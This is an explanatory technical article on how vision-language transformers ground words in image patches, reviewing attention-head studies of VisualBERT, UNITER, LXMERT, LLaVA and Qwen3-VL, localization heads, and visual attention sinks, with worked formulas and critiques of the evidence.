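# Attention heads and shared embeddings as evidence of how vision-language transformers connect image patches to words

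## How image patches and words meet in vision-language transformers

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes both images and text as input. Some write answers to questions about a photograph, such as "What colour is the cup?", while others score how well a caption matches a photograph. Most of these models are transformers, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. Each token has its own vector (a list of numbers), which the transformer updates in a series of layers.

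To answer a question about a cup's color from a picture, a model has to connect the word "cup" with the part of the image that shows the cup. Researchers call linking a word or phrase to the part of the image it refers to grounding. The answer alone does not reveal whether grounding took place, because a model can also reply "white" because many cups in its training data were white. Researchers therefore look inside the network. They commonly examine the attention weights between the word and the parts of the image, or check whether a matching image and phrase lie close together in a shared vector space. How much they can infer from either method depends on where in the network image and text interact, which differs among the main designs.

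### From an image to a sequence of vectors

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that an almost unmodified transformer can classify images once they are turned into sequences. Their Vision Transformer cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P by P pixels. It writes each patch's pixel values in a row and multiplies the row by a learned matrix to produce one vector per patch.

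For example, a 336 × 336 pixel image split into 14 × 14 pixel patches has 24 × 24 = 576 patches. With three colour channels, each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, and the "Large" Vision Transformer maps them to a vector of 1,024 numbers.

A transformer has no built-in way to represent the order of its inputs, so it would treat an image with shuffled patches like the original. The Vision Transformer therefore adds a learned position embedding to each patch vector, a different one for each place in the sequence. It also puts an extra vector at the front, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. The model uses this token's state after the last layer as the summary of the whole image.

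From the first layer on, every patch can exchange information with every other patch. After two dozen layers, the vector at a patch's position may hold information from the far side of the picture. A highlighted square on an attention map therefore marks a position in the sequence, which corresponds only roughly to a set of pixels.

*Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models*, a survey by Vatsa, Jain and Singh (2024), distinguishes models that use patches from models that use regions, which are boxes drawn beforehand by a separate object detector. Regions came into use before patches. Grounding is harder with patches, because a model with regions chooses from a short list of detected objects, while a model with patches has to find the object among several hundred squares that cut across its outline.

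### Attention, head by head

Tokens in a transformer layer exchange information only through the attention heads (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*). Each layer has many heads, which work in parallel and copy information from some tokens to others. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of the receiving token and the keys of the possible source tokens determine how much of each source token's value the head copies.

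For a receiving token i and a source token j, the score is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of their length d:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The softmax function then converts the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Suppose the receiving token is the word "cup" and there are only three patches, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. If all three patches matched the word equally badly, each would still get a weight of one third. A high weight means that a patch scored higher than the others, but it may still match the word poorly.

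The head adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and a further learned matrix brings the sum back to the full vector length. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, fold the two matrices into one, here W, and write the output of a head for token i as a weighted sum of transformed vectors:

output for token i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · (xⱼ W)

Here xⱼ is the vector of source token j as it enters the layer. A patch's contribution to a word depends on both its attention weight and the size of its transformed vector, so a patch with a large weight can still contribute little.

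The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the token's existing vector. A small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, then adds its own output. The running vector that every layer adds to is the token's residual stream.

Each attention head has its own matrices and therefore its own weights. A modest model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 sets of weights for the same word and image. An attention map overlays the weights from one text token to all the image patches on the picture. It therefore always shows either the weights of a particular head or an average that the researcher chose.

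Designs also differ in which tokens can exchange information. In what Vaswani and colleagues call an encoder, every token can draw on every other. In a decoder, which generates text from left to right, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The decoder sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another.

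### Two encoders, compared at the end

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI presented CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP processes the image and the caption in separate encoders, each of which outputs a single vector, and connects the two only at the last step. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (Nam, Im and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in the versions of CLIP built on a Vision Transformer, the image vector is the final state of the class token and the text vector is the final state of the token that marks the end of the caption. A learned projection on each side then maps these vectors into a joint embedding, a vector space in which images and texts can be compared.

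The measure of closeness there is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and it ignores length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

CLIP processes patches and words in separate encoders, so none of its attention heads connects a patch with a word. The last layer of the image encoder has a vector for every patch, but training compares only a summary vector for the whole image with the text.

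Radford and colleagues first tried to train a network to predict the exact words of each caption. This turned out to be slow, and they switched to an easier task, namely picking out which caption belongs to which image. They collected 400 million image-text pairs and fed them to CLIP in batches of 32,768. A batch of that size allows more than a billion pairings of an image with a text, of which 32,768 are correct. Training raises the cosine similarity of the correct pairings relative to the others by means of a contrastive loss. For image i in a batch of N pairs, following the formula in *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), the loss is

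ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(vᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(vᵢ, tₖ)/τ) ]

where vᵢ is the vector of the image, tᵢ that of its own caption, and the sum runs over all N captions in the batch. The fraction is a softmax again, this time over captions instead of patches. The temperature τ is a learned number that controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. CLIP computes the same loss in the other direction, from each caption to all the images, and averages the two. The supervision consists solely of the information which text came with which image, as *Generative Models* (2026) notes.

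The loss rewards ranking the right caption above the others in the batch, but sets no target for how similar a matching pair should be. For example, suppose a batch has two captions and the temperature is 0.01, the lowest CLIP allows. If the right caption has a similarity of 0.30 to the image and the wrong one 0.25, the softmax gives the right caption a probability of about 0.993. Similarities of 0.80 and 0.75 give the same probability because the difference is still 0.05. A cosine similarity of 0.30 therefore doesn't indicate a weak match, and trained models do keep image vectors and text vectors in separate regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap. The loss also compares the right caption only with the others that happen to be in its batch.

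### One encoder for words and regions

Li, Yatskar and colleagues (2019), in *VisualBERT*, took the opposite approach. They extended BERT, a text encoder, by putting image regions from an object detector into the same sequence as the words of the sentence. All tokens pass through the same 12 layers, where any word can attend to any region and vice versa. The researchers first trained the model on about 100,000 images, with five captions each, to fill in masked words and to decide whether a caption belonged to the image. Neither task provides labels that match regions to words, so any head that attends to the right region for a word does so as a by-product of training.

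*UNITER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) kept the single-encoder design but added a training task for aligning words with image regions. The task treats the words and the regions as two distributions of equal mass and looks for the way of moving one onto the other that minimizes the total distance, weighted by the mass moved. The distance between a word and a region is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, and training lowers the total. Because this objective rewards something very close to placing words near their regions, finding them close together in UNITER is less surprising and less informative than it would be in VisualBERT.

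LXMERT, by Tan and Bansal (2019), is the two-stream variant of this design. Nine layers process the sentence, and five layers separately process 36 detected objects. Five more layers then connect the streams through cross-attention in both directions. As a result, a weight of 0.3 on an image region means something different in LXMERT than in VisualBERT. In LXMERT, each word's cross-attention weights cover only the 36 objects and add up to 1, even for a word like "the". In VisualBERT, the softmax runs over words and regions together, so a head can put almost no weight on the image.

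### A language model with visual tokens in front

Most chat systems that accept images follow a third design, which adds vision to an existing language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a widely studied example that joins CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna with a single learned matrix. The matrix converts each patch vector from the encoder into a visual token, a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) represents the resulting input as one sequence of 576 visual tokens followed by the text tokens.

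Liu and colleagues first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image-text pairs. They then trained the matrix and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. They never changed the image encoder's weights, so it kept what it had learned from contrastive training, including any shortcomings.

Qwen3-VL, a newer model family, departs from this scheme in ways that affect both readings. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network merges the features of 2 × 2 neighbouring patches into one visual token, so each cell of an attention map covers four patches. The encoder stays frozen only during the first stage of training. In a technique called DeepStack, the model also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the residual streams of the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model. IBM's Granite models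 use a similar technique with the same name, although *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that the implementations differ considerably in what they add. In both families, a visual token's representation depends on the features added inside the language model as well as on its initial input.

The language model in this design is a decoder, whose mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In the usual arrangement, which Kang and colleagues describe in *See What You Are Told*, general instructions come first, then the image, then the user's question. In the first layer, a visual token therefore gives the question's words a weight of zero, and its output vector is the same whatever the question. The same is true in every later layer, because visual tokens there draw only on vectors that do not depend on the question. The features that Qwen3-VL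 adds to these vectors do not depend on the question either, since they come from an encoder that receives no text.

With the same image and instructions, the visual tokens are therefore identical in every layer whether the question is "What colour is the cup?" or "How many people are there?" The model selects image information relevant to the question only at the text positions, where later tokens attend to the visual ones. In VisualBERT, by contrast, the sentence can change the region vectors from the first layer on.

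The argument holds only if the image comes before the question, because visual tokens can depend on a question that precedes them. During training, Liu and colleagues randomly placed the opening question before or after the image.

The left-to-right order also affects which word to draw an attention map from. In "the cup on the left", the token "cup" has no information from "on the left", because those words come later. Kang and colleagues, in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, therefore use the query of the last text token to represent the whole sentence. That token's attention weights on the visual tokens usually add up to less than 1, because the softmax also covers the instructions and the preceding words.

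### Three claims that a reading may have to support

Suppose that the attention map of some head for the word "cup" highlights the cup, or that the image vector lies close to the phrase "a white cup". A researcher might cite this in support of three claims:

- The reading coincides with the right object, or the right description.
- The model uses what the reading shows when it produces its answer.
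- The reading tells right answers from wrong ones.

These claims are largely independent, so each needs its own kind of test. A head can attend to the cup while the answer "white" comes from word patterns the model learned from text. A head the model does rely on may attend to the cup just as strongly when the model gets the colour wrong, because finding an object and recognising its colour are different steps.

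Researchers can compare a reading from the model, such as an attention map, with boxes, outlines or captions that people have supplied. This kind of observation can show how often the reading matches the right object. For example, Kang and colleagues turn the maps of individual heads into black-and-white masks and measure how much they overlap with the object's true outline.

Researchers can show that a model's answer depends on part of the model or its input by changing that part and recording the effect on the output. The typical intervention is ablation, or switching off a head. Almost any damage may lower performance somewhat, so an intervention needs a control. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang and colleagues masked a chosen set of visual tokens and, for comparison, an equal number of random ones.

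Researchers can find out whether the reading could be used to warn of errors by comparing its values on questions the model answered correctly with those on questions it answered incorrectly.

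## Attention heads that point at the named object, from VisualBERT to LLaVA

The first of the three claims, that a reading coincides with the right object, is the easiest to test. Annotators have drawn boxes around named objects in large collections of photographs, so researchers can count how often a head attends most to the object a phrase names. They did this for VisualBERT in 2019 and for LLaVA and similar chat models in 2025.

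### Scoring the heads of VisualBERT

To see which image regions the words in VisualBERT attend to, Li and colleagues used Flickr30K Entities, a dataset of about 30,000 captioned photographs in which annotators linked phrases to boxes in the image. They tested how well each of the model's 144 attention heads matched phrases to regions without training it for the task. For each phrase, they took the region with the highest attention weight, ignoring attention to other words, and compared it with the annotated box.

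Li, Yatskar and colleagues (2020) reported the results in a shorter paper, *What Does BERT with Vision Look At?* They counted a region as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box was at least 0.5. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A box of the right size but shifted left by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5, so the criterion accepts fairly loose matches.

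The best head found the right region for 50.77% of the phrases, while always choosing the region the object detector was most confident about was right for 17.33%. Accuracy peaked in the upper layers. In one photograph, the words "woman" and "husband" both attended largely to the woman at first, but by the last layers each attended to the right person.

Li and colleagues also trained VisualBERT on the links between phrases and boxes, adding an attention block for the task. That version scored 70.40%, out of a maximum of 86.97% possible with the detector's regions. A single head from the model not trained on these links covered some 60% of the distance between the baseline and the trained version. This figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best of 144 heads using the same data they scored it on. They had also trained the model further on Flickr30K captions, so its training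 included text in the style of the test material, though not the boxes.

A more serious caveat is that the scoring ignored attention to words. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to other words, 6% to the right region and 4% to all the other regions. It counts as correct, although most of the information in its output comes from words. Li and colleagues pointed this out, using the example of a head that gives only 10% of its attention to the image. They described a head as "actively paying attention to the image" only if it gives the image more than 20% on average.

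They also applied this 20% limit when testing words that don't name an object. In "man wearing a white shirt", for example, "wearing" may attend to the man. The researchers used a parser to identify the grammatical relations between words, then looked for the head that most often attended from one word to the region of the other for each relation. The best head was right in 44.64% of cases for verbs and their subjects, against 23.19% for the detector baseline, and in 67.44% for numerals and the nouns they count, against 23.15%.

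Li and colleagues call this syntactic grounding and consider it a natural by-product of working out which man the caption means. But in their table, the best head for punctuation also reached 48.80% against 23.32%, even though punctuation doesn't refer to anything in a photograph. Perhaps some heads attend to the main object of the caption from almost any token. Whatever the reason, an attention map for one word can highlight an object that a different word names.

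### Weak links in UNITER and LXMERT

*Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) examined two other models of the same generation, the two-stream LXMERT and the single-encoder UNITER, which, like VisualBERT, has 144 heads. The researchers added the annotated boxes to the detected regions so that the right region was always in the input.

Few of UNITER's heads connect image and text. For each head and image-caption pair, Cao and colleagues checked whether at least one image region placed more than half of its attention on the text. Only 15% of the heads met this condition in more than half of the pairs, although one head met it in 92%.

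The researchers then measured the attention weights between a region and the phrase that describes it, in both directions. If a phrase had several words, they used the highest weight. For each type of object they reported the head with the highest average. As a control, they did the same for regions with random phrases and for phrases with random regions, choosing the best head anew. In UNITER the averages were as follows:

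| Type of object | Region to its phrase | Region to a random phrase | Phrase to its region | Phrase to a random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.165 | 0.106 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| Body parts | 0.108 | 0.084 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| Scene | 0.151 | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| Clothing | 0.157 | 0.092 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Animals | 0.285 | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.047 |
| Instruments | 0.244 | 0.091 | 0.042 | 0.031 |
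| Vehicles | 0.194 | 0.112 | 0.065 | 0.039 |

An attention map drawn from a word shows the weights in the fourth column. For every type, these are lower than the weights from regions to words, and for clothing they are no higher than the weights for random regions. LXMERT has the same weakness. Although a word's cross-attention in LXMERT goes entirely to the image, phrases for people gave the correct region an average weight of only 0.063, compared with 0.057 for a random region.

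A head that is usually right by a small margin might not stand out in averages, so Cao and colleagues also counted how often the selected head gave the true pair more attention than any other pair. The share was 59% for instruments and 53% for animals, but 37% for clothing, 33% for people, 28% for scenes and 23% for body parts. They take these numbers as support for the heads they selected, but for four of the six types the strongest link was wrong more than half the time. They do not specify which of the two models the shares describe.

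The researchers also tested whether the heads together held information that no single head did. They trained a linear classifier to predict from the attention weights of all 144 heads whether a phrase and a region matched. It was right in 52.04% of cases for UNITER and 53.68% for LXMERT, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier that used the vectors of the phrase and the region did somewhat better, with up to 59.12% for UNITER.

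The classifier did much better at naming the type of link, such as "people" or "animals". It reached 75.10% for UNITER and 54.47% for LXMERT, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Cao and colleagues call this encouraging, but two details in their appendix make it less so. Untrained copies of the models, with random weights, already gave 58% for UNITER and 66% for LXMERT, so training made LXMERT's attention less useful for this task. The data also contained only true pairs. The 52.04% is the better measure of grounding because this task never required the classifier to tell the right region from a wrong one.

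Differences in both model and task could explain why a VisualBERT head nonetheless finds the right region for half of all phrases. Li and colleagues compared regions within one image, whereas the classifier had to apply one standard to all images. Suppose a head gives the right region its highest weight in two pictures, 0.30 in a simple one and 0.06 in a crowded one. Ranking the regions gives the right answer both times, but a fixed threshold of 0.1 misses the second. Attention weights may thus be more useful for finding an object known to be in the picture than for deciding whether a phrase fits the picture.

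In *Behind the Scene*, Cao and colleagues also sorted UNITER's vectors into two clusters at each layer and measured how well the clusters matched the division into words and regions, with 1 for a perfect match. On Flickr30K Entities the score fell from 0.36 in the first layer to 0.20 in the last, so words and regions became harder to tell apart. In the upper layers of both single-encoder models, a region's vector may therefore already contain information from the caption, and a word that attends to the region may be responding partly to other words.

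### How to find localization heads in LLaVA

In LLaVA, this mixing cannot occur when the image comes before the text. The visual tokens then have the same keys for every phrase, so if a head's attention moves from the cup to the plate when the phrase changes, a change in the query must be the cause.

In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang and colleagues looked for heads that point at the named object in ten models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They used RefCOCO, a dataset of short phrases that people wrote to single out one object in a photograph, such as "third from right". Their method finds the relevant heads without using the true positions of the objects. A model like LLaVA-1.5-7B, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA's successor, has more than a thousand heads to search.

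Kang and colleagues' method starts with each head's attention weights from the last text token, which represents the whole phrase, to all the visual tokens. They excluded the first two layers of the language model because early layers are known to work differently from the rest.

The researchers next added up each head's attention weights on the image and averaged this attention sum over 1,000 random image-phrase pairs from the RefCOCO training set. Most heads had a low sum. They sorted the heads by their sums and discarded those below the point where the resulting curve bends most sharply, which was 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. This removes the kind of head that Li and colleagues had warned about, which ranks the regions well but gives the image hardly any attention.

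The remaining heads attend to the image, though not necessarily to one place in it. To measure how concentrated a map is, Kang and colleagues used spatial entropy. They set every cell of the map above the mean to 1 and the rest to 0. They then grouped the cells with a 1 into connected components, where cells that touch at a side or a corner belong together. If |Cₙ| is the number of cells in component n, its share of all the marked cells is

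P(Cₙ) = |Cₙ| / Σₘ |Cₘ|

and the spatial entropy of the map A is

H(A) = −Σₙ P(Cₙ) log P(Cₙ)

If a map has ten marked patches, nine in one component and one on its own, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is then 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). If the ten patches form five components of two patches each, every share is 0.2 and the entropy is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. A single component of any size has an entropy of 0. An appendix to the paper gives the range as 0 to 1, which doesn't agree with the formula, but this doesn't affect the method because it uses only how the heads rank by entropy.

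For each of the 1,000 pairs, the researchers listed the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those above the threshold. A head's selection frequency is the share of pairs for which it was listed. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 was selected most often, followed by head 13 of the same layer. The top three heads stayed the same when the researchers changed the threshold or listed between one and 14 heads per pair.

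Kang and colleagues waited until this point to compare the black-and-white maps with the objects' true outlines, by calculating the average IoU for each head. Heads that were selected more often tended to overlap more with the objects. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was above 0.7 in every model. The calculation covered only heads selected for at least 1% of the pairs, so it doesn't rule out that some head with a scattered map also overlaps the object.

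Kang and colleagues produced a box from the top three heads, which they call localization heads. They smoothed the three maps slightly, added them together and again marked the cells above the mean. They then drew the smallest box that contains the largest connected shape.

### Accuracy on RefCOCO

The researchers counted a box as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5, as in the VisualBERT analysis. On the RefCOCO validation set, the three heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 86.5%. GroundVLP, the best earlier method that needs no task-specific training, reached 65.0%, and Ferret-7B, a model fine-tuned to write box coordinates, reached 87.5%. The table also includes two related datasets, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, the latter with longer phrases.

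| Method | Trained for the task | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundVLP | no | 65.0 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| Three heads of DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | no | 73.2 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| Three heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B | no | 86.5 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| Three heads of LLaVA-1.5-13B | no | 87.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Ferret-7B | yes | 87.5 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| CogVLM-17B | yes | 92.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |

These results are hard to explain unless the heads respond to the text. RefCOCO has about seven phrases per image, and they often describe different objects. A head that always attended to the most prominent object would be wrong whenever the phrase referred to another one. The heads also located objects from less direct descriptions. On ReasonSeg, where a query may be "the container used for drinking" instead of "the mug", the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 48.7 on the test set, compared with 48.8 for LISA-7B,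 a model fine-tuned to outline objects.

On ReasonSeg and other tasks that require an outline, the heads supply only a box, which a separate segmentation model called SAM converts into an outline, so the scores also depend on SAM. The term "training-free" describes only the method. Kang and colleagues suspect that the models learned about locations from box coordinates in their training data.

The method is much weaker in small models. On RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, the heads of DeepSeek-VL-1.3B did worse than GroundVLP. F-LMM trains an additional network to produce outlines from the attention weights of all heads. With DeepSeek-VL-1.3B on RefCOCO, its outlines scored 75.0, while those from the three heads scored 56.3. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores were 75.2 and 74.2. Perhaps the three heads do worse in the small model because it spreads location information over more heads, although F-LMM's extra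 network may also have learned to correct poor attention maps.

### Why the average over all heads fails

Before looking at single heads, Kang and colleagues averaged the attention maps over all layers and heads, as researchers commonly do for other kinds of image models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the averaged map was sparse and noisy and gave little indication of where the object was. They show this with example images but do not report a score.

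Averaging the weights of all heads can hide an accurate head. In a hypothetical model with 1,000 heads, three give a patch on the cup a weight of 0.3, and the other 997 give it 0.001. A hundred heads give a patch in a corner of the picture a weight of 0.1, and the other 900 give it 0.001. The average weight is about 0.002 for the cup and 0.011 for the corner, so the corner appears more than five times as bright, although three heads point clearly at the cup. Real models have attention sinks, which are tokens that receive high weights regardless of the word.

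Averaging attention heads starts to lower scores well before all heads are included. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 70.3 for outlines on RefCOCO with one head, 74.2 with three, 74.1 with four and 65.4 with five. The other nine models also did clearly worse with five heads than with four. An averaged map that misses the object is therefore not evidence that the model failed to find it.

### Compact maps in the wrong place

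Low entropy means only that a map's attention is concentrated in few connected regions. A map that marks a single patch of sky has an entropy of 0, and so does a map that marks one connected region covering half the picture. For the phrase "the two dogs", a map that marks both dogs equally and nothing else has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, so it would rank below both of those maps.

Kang and colleagues tested the two criteria for selecting heads, attention sum and entropy, on the RefCOCO validation set with LLaVA-1.5-13B. The selected heads produced a correct box in 23.9% of cases using attention sum alone, 31.3% using entropy alone, and 87.2% using both. Accuracy fell to 67.4% when they applied both criteria but chose new heads for each image instead of using the same three throughout. So on a single image, the most compact maps often belong to heads that attend to something other than the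 named object.

Selection over 1,000 images filters out most of these heads, and Kang and colleagues conclude that it ensures the chosen heads follow the text. But a head that always formed a compact blob in the centre of the picture would also have a high selection frequency. The evidence that the chosen heads follow the text comes from the comparison with the true outlines and boxes. Anyone applying the procedure to a new model would need to repeat that comparison before trusting the heads it selects.

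The selection was also made under favourable conditions, because every RefCOCO phrase describes an object in the picture. These heads' attention maps always have a highest point, and the method always draws a box. The accuracy figures therefore don't show what the heads do when a question mentions a cup that isn't in the picture.

### From a readable location to the model's answer

Kang and colleagues conclude that these models "implicitly focus on relevant image regions to generate informative text outputs". They have good evidence that the models focus on relevant regions, but they did not test whether the models use this focus to generate text, since they did not switch off any heads or alter the heads' attention to see whether the answers changed.

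One of their own results suggests that a model's heads can locate an object even when its text output gives the wrong position. The researchers had three models write the object's box coordinates as text on RefCOCOg. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right in 2.92% of cases and LLaVA-1.5-13B in 5.28%, while boxes from the same models' localization heads were right in 82.3% and 84.3%. The researchers think the heads may only indirectly support ordinary text generation.

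Despite these low scores, the heads may still matter for other answers. To write coordinates, a model has to convert a position into numbers, which it may never have learned to do well. But it can name the colour of a cup using only information from the patches on the cup, which a head that attends to them could copy directly. The scores show that a location readable from the heads doesn't always reach the answer, but they don't show how often it does.

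Kang and colleagues also suggest that the heads can help explain errors. In their example, the phrase refers to the third banana from the right, and a localization head of LLaVA-1.5-13B attends to both the third and the fourth. But the wrong answer is a box that their method calculated from the attention maps of such heads, so the map can hardly serve as an independent explanation of the error. For that, they would have had to compare the map with an answer that the model wrote itself.

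### Grounding heads in Qwen3-VL

More recent models also appear to have a small group of heads that attend to the relevant object. In *Mind What Matters for Reasoning*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for these heads in two Qwen3-VL models. They selected 69 of 448 heads (about 15%) in the 2-billion-parameter model and 35 of 1,152 (about 3%) in the 8-billion-parameter model.

They first had a segmentation model mark the relevant objects in each image, then kept the heads that responded strongly to the image and whose image attention fell largely inside the marked area. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, used the true outlines only to check heads they had already chosen. The result supports the finding that such heads are few, but the procedure doesn't test whether attention sum and entropy would find them in Qwen3-VL. The exact numbers also depend on where the researchers set their thresholds.

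Deng and colleagues then fine-tuned the models with an additional loss that decreases as the selected heads put more of their attention on the marked area. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers remain faithful to the image, the smaller model improved from 44.1 to 49.1. Fine-tuning on the same data without the additional loss lowered its score to 35.3. The larger model improved only from 58.5 to 59.5, and its score on MME, a broader test, fell slightly.

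In the smaller model, the best results came from applying the loss to selected heads in the last 12 of its 28 layers. The average score was 3.9 points lower with random heads from the same layers and about 6% lower with all heads. The answers therefore depend on which heads attend to the object, and the study of localization heads lacks this kind of evidence. But fine-tuning also changes how the model processes the heads' output, so the gain may not come from their attention alone. Researchers avoid this problem by leaving the weights unchanged and switching heads off, or redirecting their attention, while the model answers.

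## Patches that draw high attention from every word

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang and colleagues altered the attention of LLaVA-1.5-7B while it answered questions, without changing its weights. They studied a few patches that are bright in almost every attention map. In one photograph, the same background patches are bright for both "knife" and "cup", although they show neither object.

The researchers call this a visual attention sink, after a similar effect in language models. In those models, tokens with little meaning, such as a comma, a line break or the start-of-text marker, receive large attention weights from most other tokens.

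A patch's key in LLaVA is the same for every word of the question, so a patch that draws high attention from both "knife" and "cup" must have a key that scores well against both words' queries. The explanation should therefore lie in the patch's own vector, which Kang and colleagues examined.

### Earlier signs in LXMERT and in image encoders

Tan and Bansal found a similar pattern in text in 2019. When they plotted the attention between objects and words in LXMERT, it mostly went to nouns and pronouns. For singular nouns, it went to the article, so an object could appear to match "a" instead of the noun. They suspected that articles had taken on the role of special tokens, which give the attention heads a uniform target, but they based this on a few example plots and didn't test it.

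A patch that every word attends to could be useful because a head's attention weights have to add up to 1 even if no token is relevant. A head that puts most of its weight on a token with a very small value vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Image encoders have attention sinks too. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) recount in *To Sink or Not to Sink* that Darcet and colleagues found patches in Vision Transformers that had unusually long vectors and attracted a large share of the attention. These patches were often in plain background. Darcet and colleagues added extra tokens, called registers, to draw this attention instead, and the resulting attention maps showed objects more clearly.

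### Extreme values in two dimensions

In the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B, each token's vector has 4,096 numbers. Kang and colleagues found that in the irrelevant patches that draw high attention, the numbers in dimensions 1415 and 2533 were far larger than the rest. Researchers call such values massive activations. They also appear in these two "sink dimensions" in the marker that opens the text, and in LLaMA-2, the language model that LLaVA-1.5-7B descends from. Other language models have different sink dimensions, such as 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B.

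To classify a token with vector x, the researchers divided its values in the sink dimensions by the root mean square of all n values and took the larger result:

φ(x) = max over d in {1415, 2533} of |x_d| / √( (1/n) Σₖ xₖ² )

If all values had the same size, φ would be 1. Kang and colleagues counted a token as a sink if φ was at least 20. At that threshold, a single dimension accounts for 400/4,096, or almost 10%, of the vector's squared length.

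They chose the threshold after plotting φ against attention weight for the patches in 100 questions from the MME benchmark. Patches with high attention weights fell into two separate groups, one with low φ and one with high φ. Some patches with high φ received little attention, but the definition still counts them as sinks. The massive activations appeared in layer 2 and persisted until the last layer.

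Kang and colleagues also found that the sinks are mostly in the background, but so are most other patches. On the Pascal-VOC dataset, 90.5% of the sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all patches. On MS-COCO the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. A bright background patch may well be a sink, but its position alone is weak evidence of that.

### What happens without the sinks

To test whether the answers depend on the sinks, Kang and colleagues blocked all attention from text tokens to visual sinks and ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture. Performance barely changed, but it dropped substantially when they instead blocked attention to an equal number of random patches. They report both results only in a chart.

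The control isn't quite equivalent. The researchers drew new random patches in every layer, whereas the sinks stay largely the same, so the random masking affected many more patches overall. They acknowledge this, and also that blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. They blocked only the attention from text tokens to the sinks, so information from the sinks could still reach the text through later patches.

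A second test measured how much the sinks add to the residual stream of the text tokens. The contribution of patch j to token i is the norm, or length, of the vector that the head copies from it:

contribution = ‖αᵢⱼ · (xⱼ W)‖ = αᵢⱼ · ‖xⱼ W‖

As before, αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and xⱼ W the transformed value. Suppose a head gives three patches the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as in the earlier example with the word "cup", and the first patch is a sink with a very small value:

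| Patch | Attention weight | Norm of transformed value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Second patch | 0.24 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Third patch | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

Kang and colleagues found that visual sinks, the patches that draw high attention from every word, contributed much less on average than visual tokens in general when they tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE.

Norms ignore direction, however, so small contributions that point the same way can add up to more than large ones that cancel out. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, therefore compared the attention output with and without the sinks' combined contribution in newer models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Pixtral-12B. In four models with strong sinks, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's norm.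 Removing their contribution hardly changed the output's direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.98).

### A key that matches the sink in the text

Massive activations don't identify sinks in every model. Zhang and colleagues defined a sink as a patch outside the relevant object that receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly across all patches. They used V*, a set of questions about small details in large images, with boxes marking the objects asked about. Seven of their ten models had strong sinks, but in the three Gemma-4 models among them, the sinks' vectors were not unusually long.

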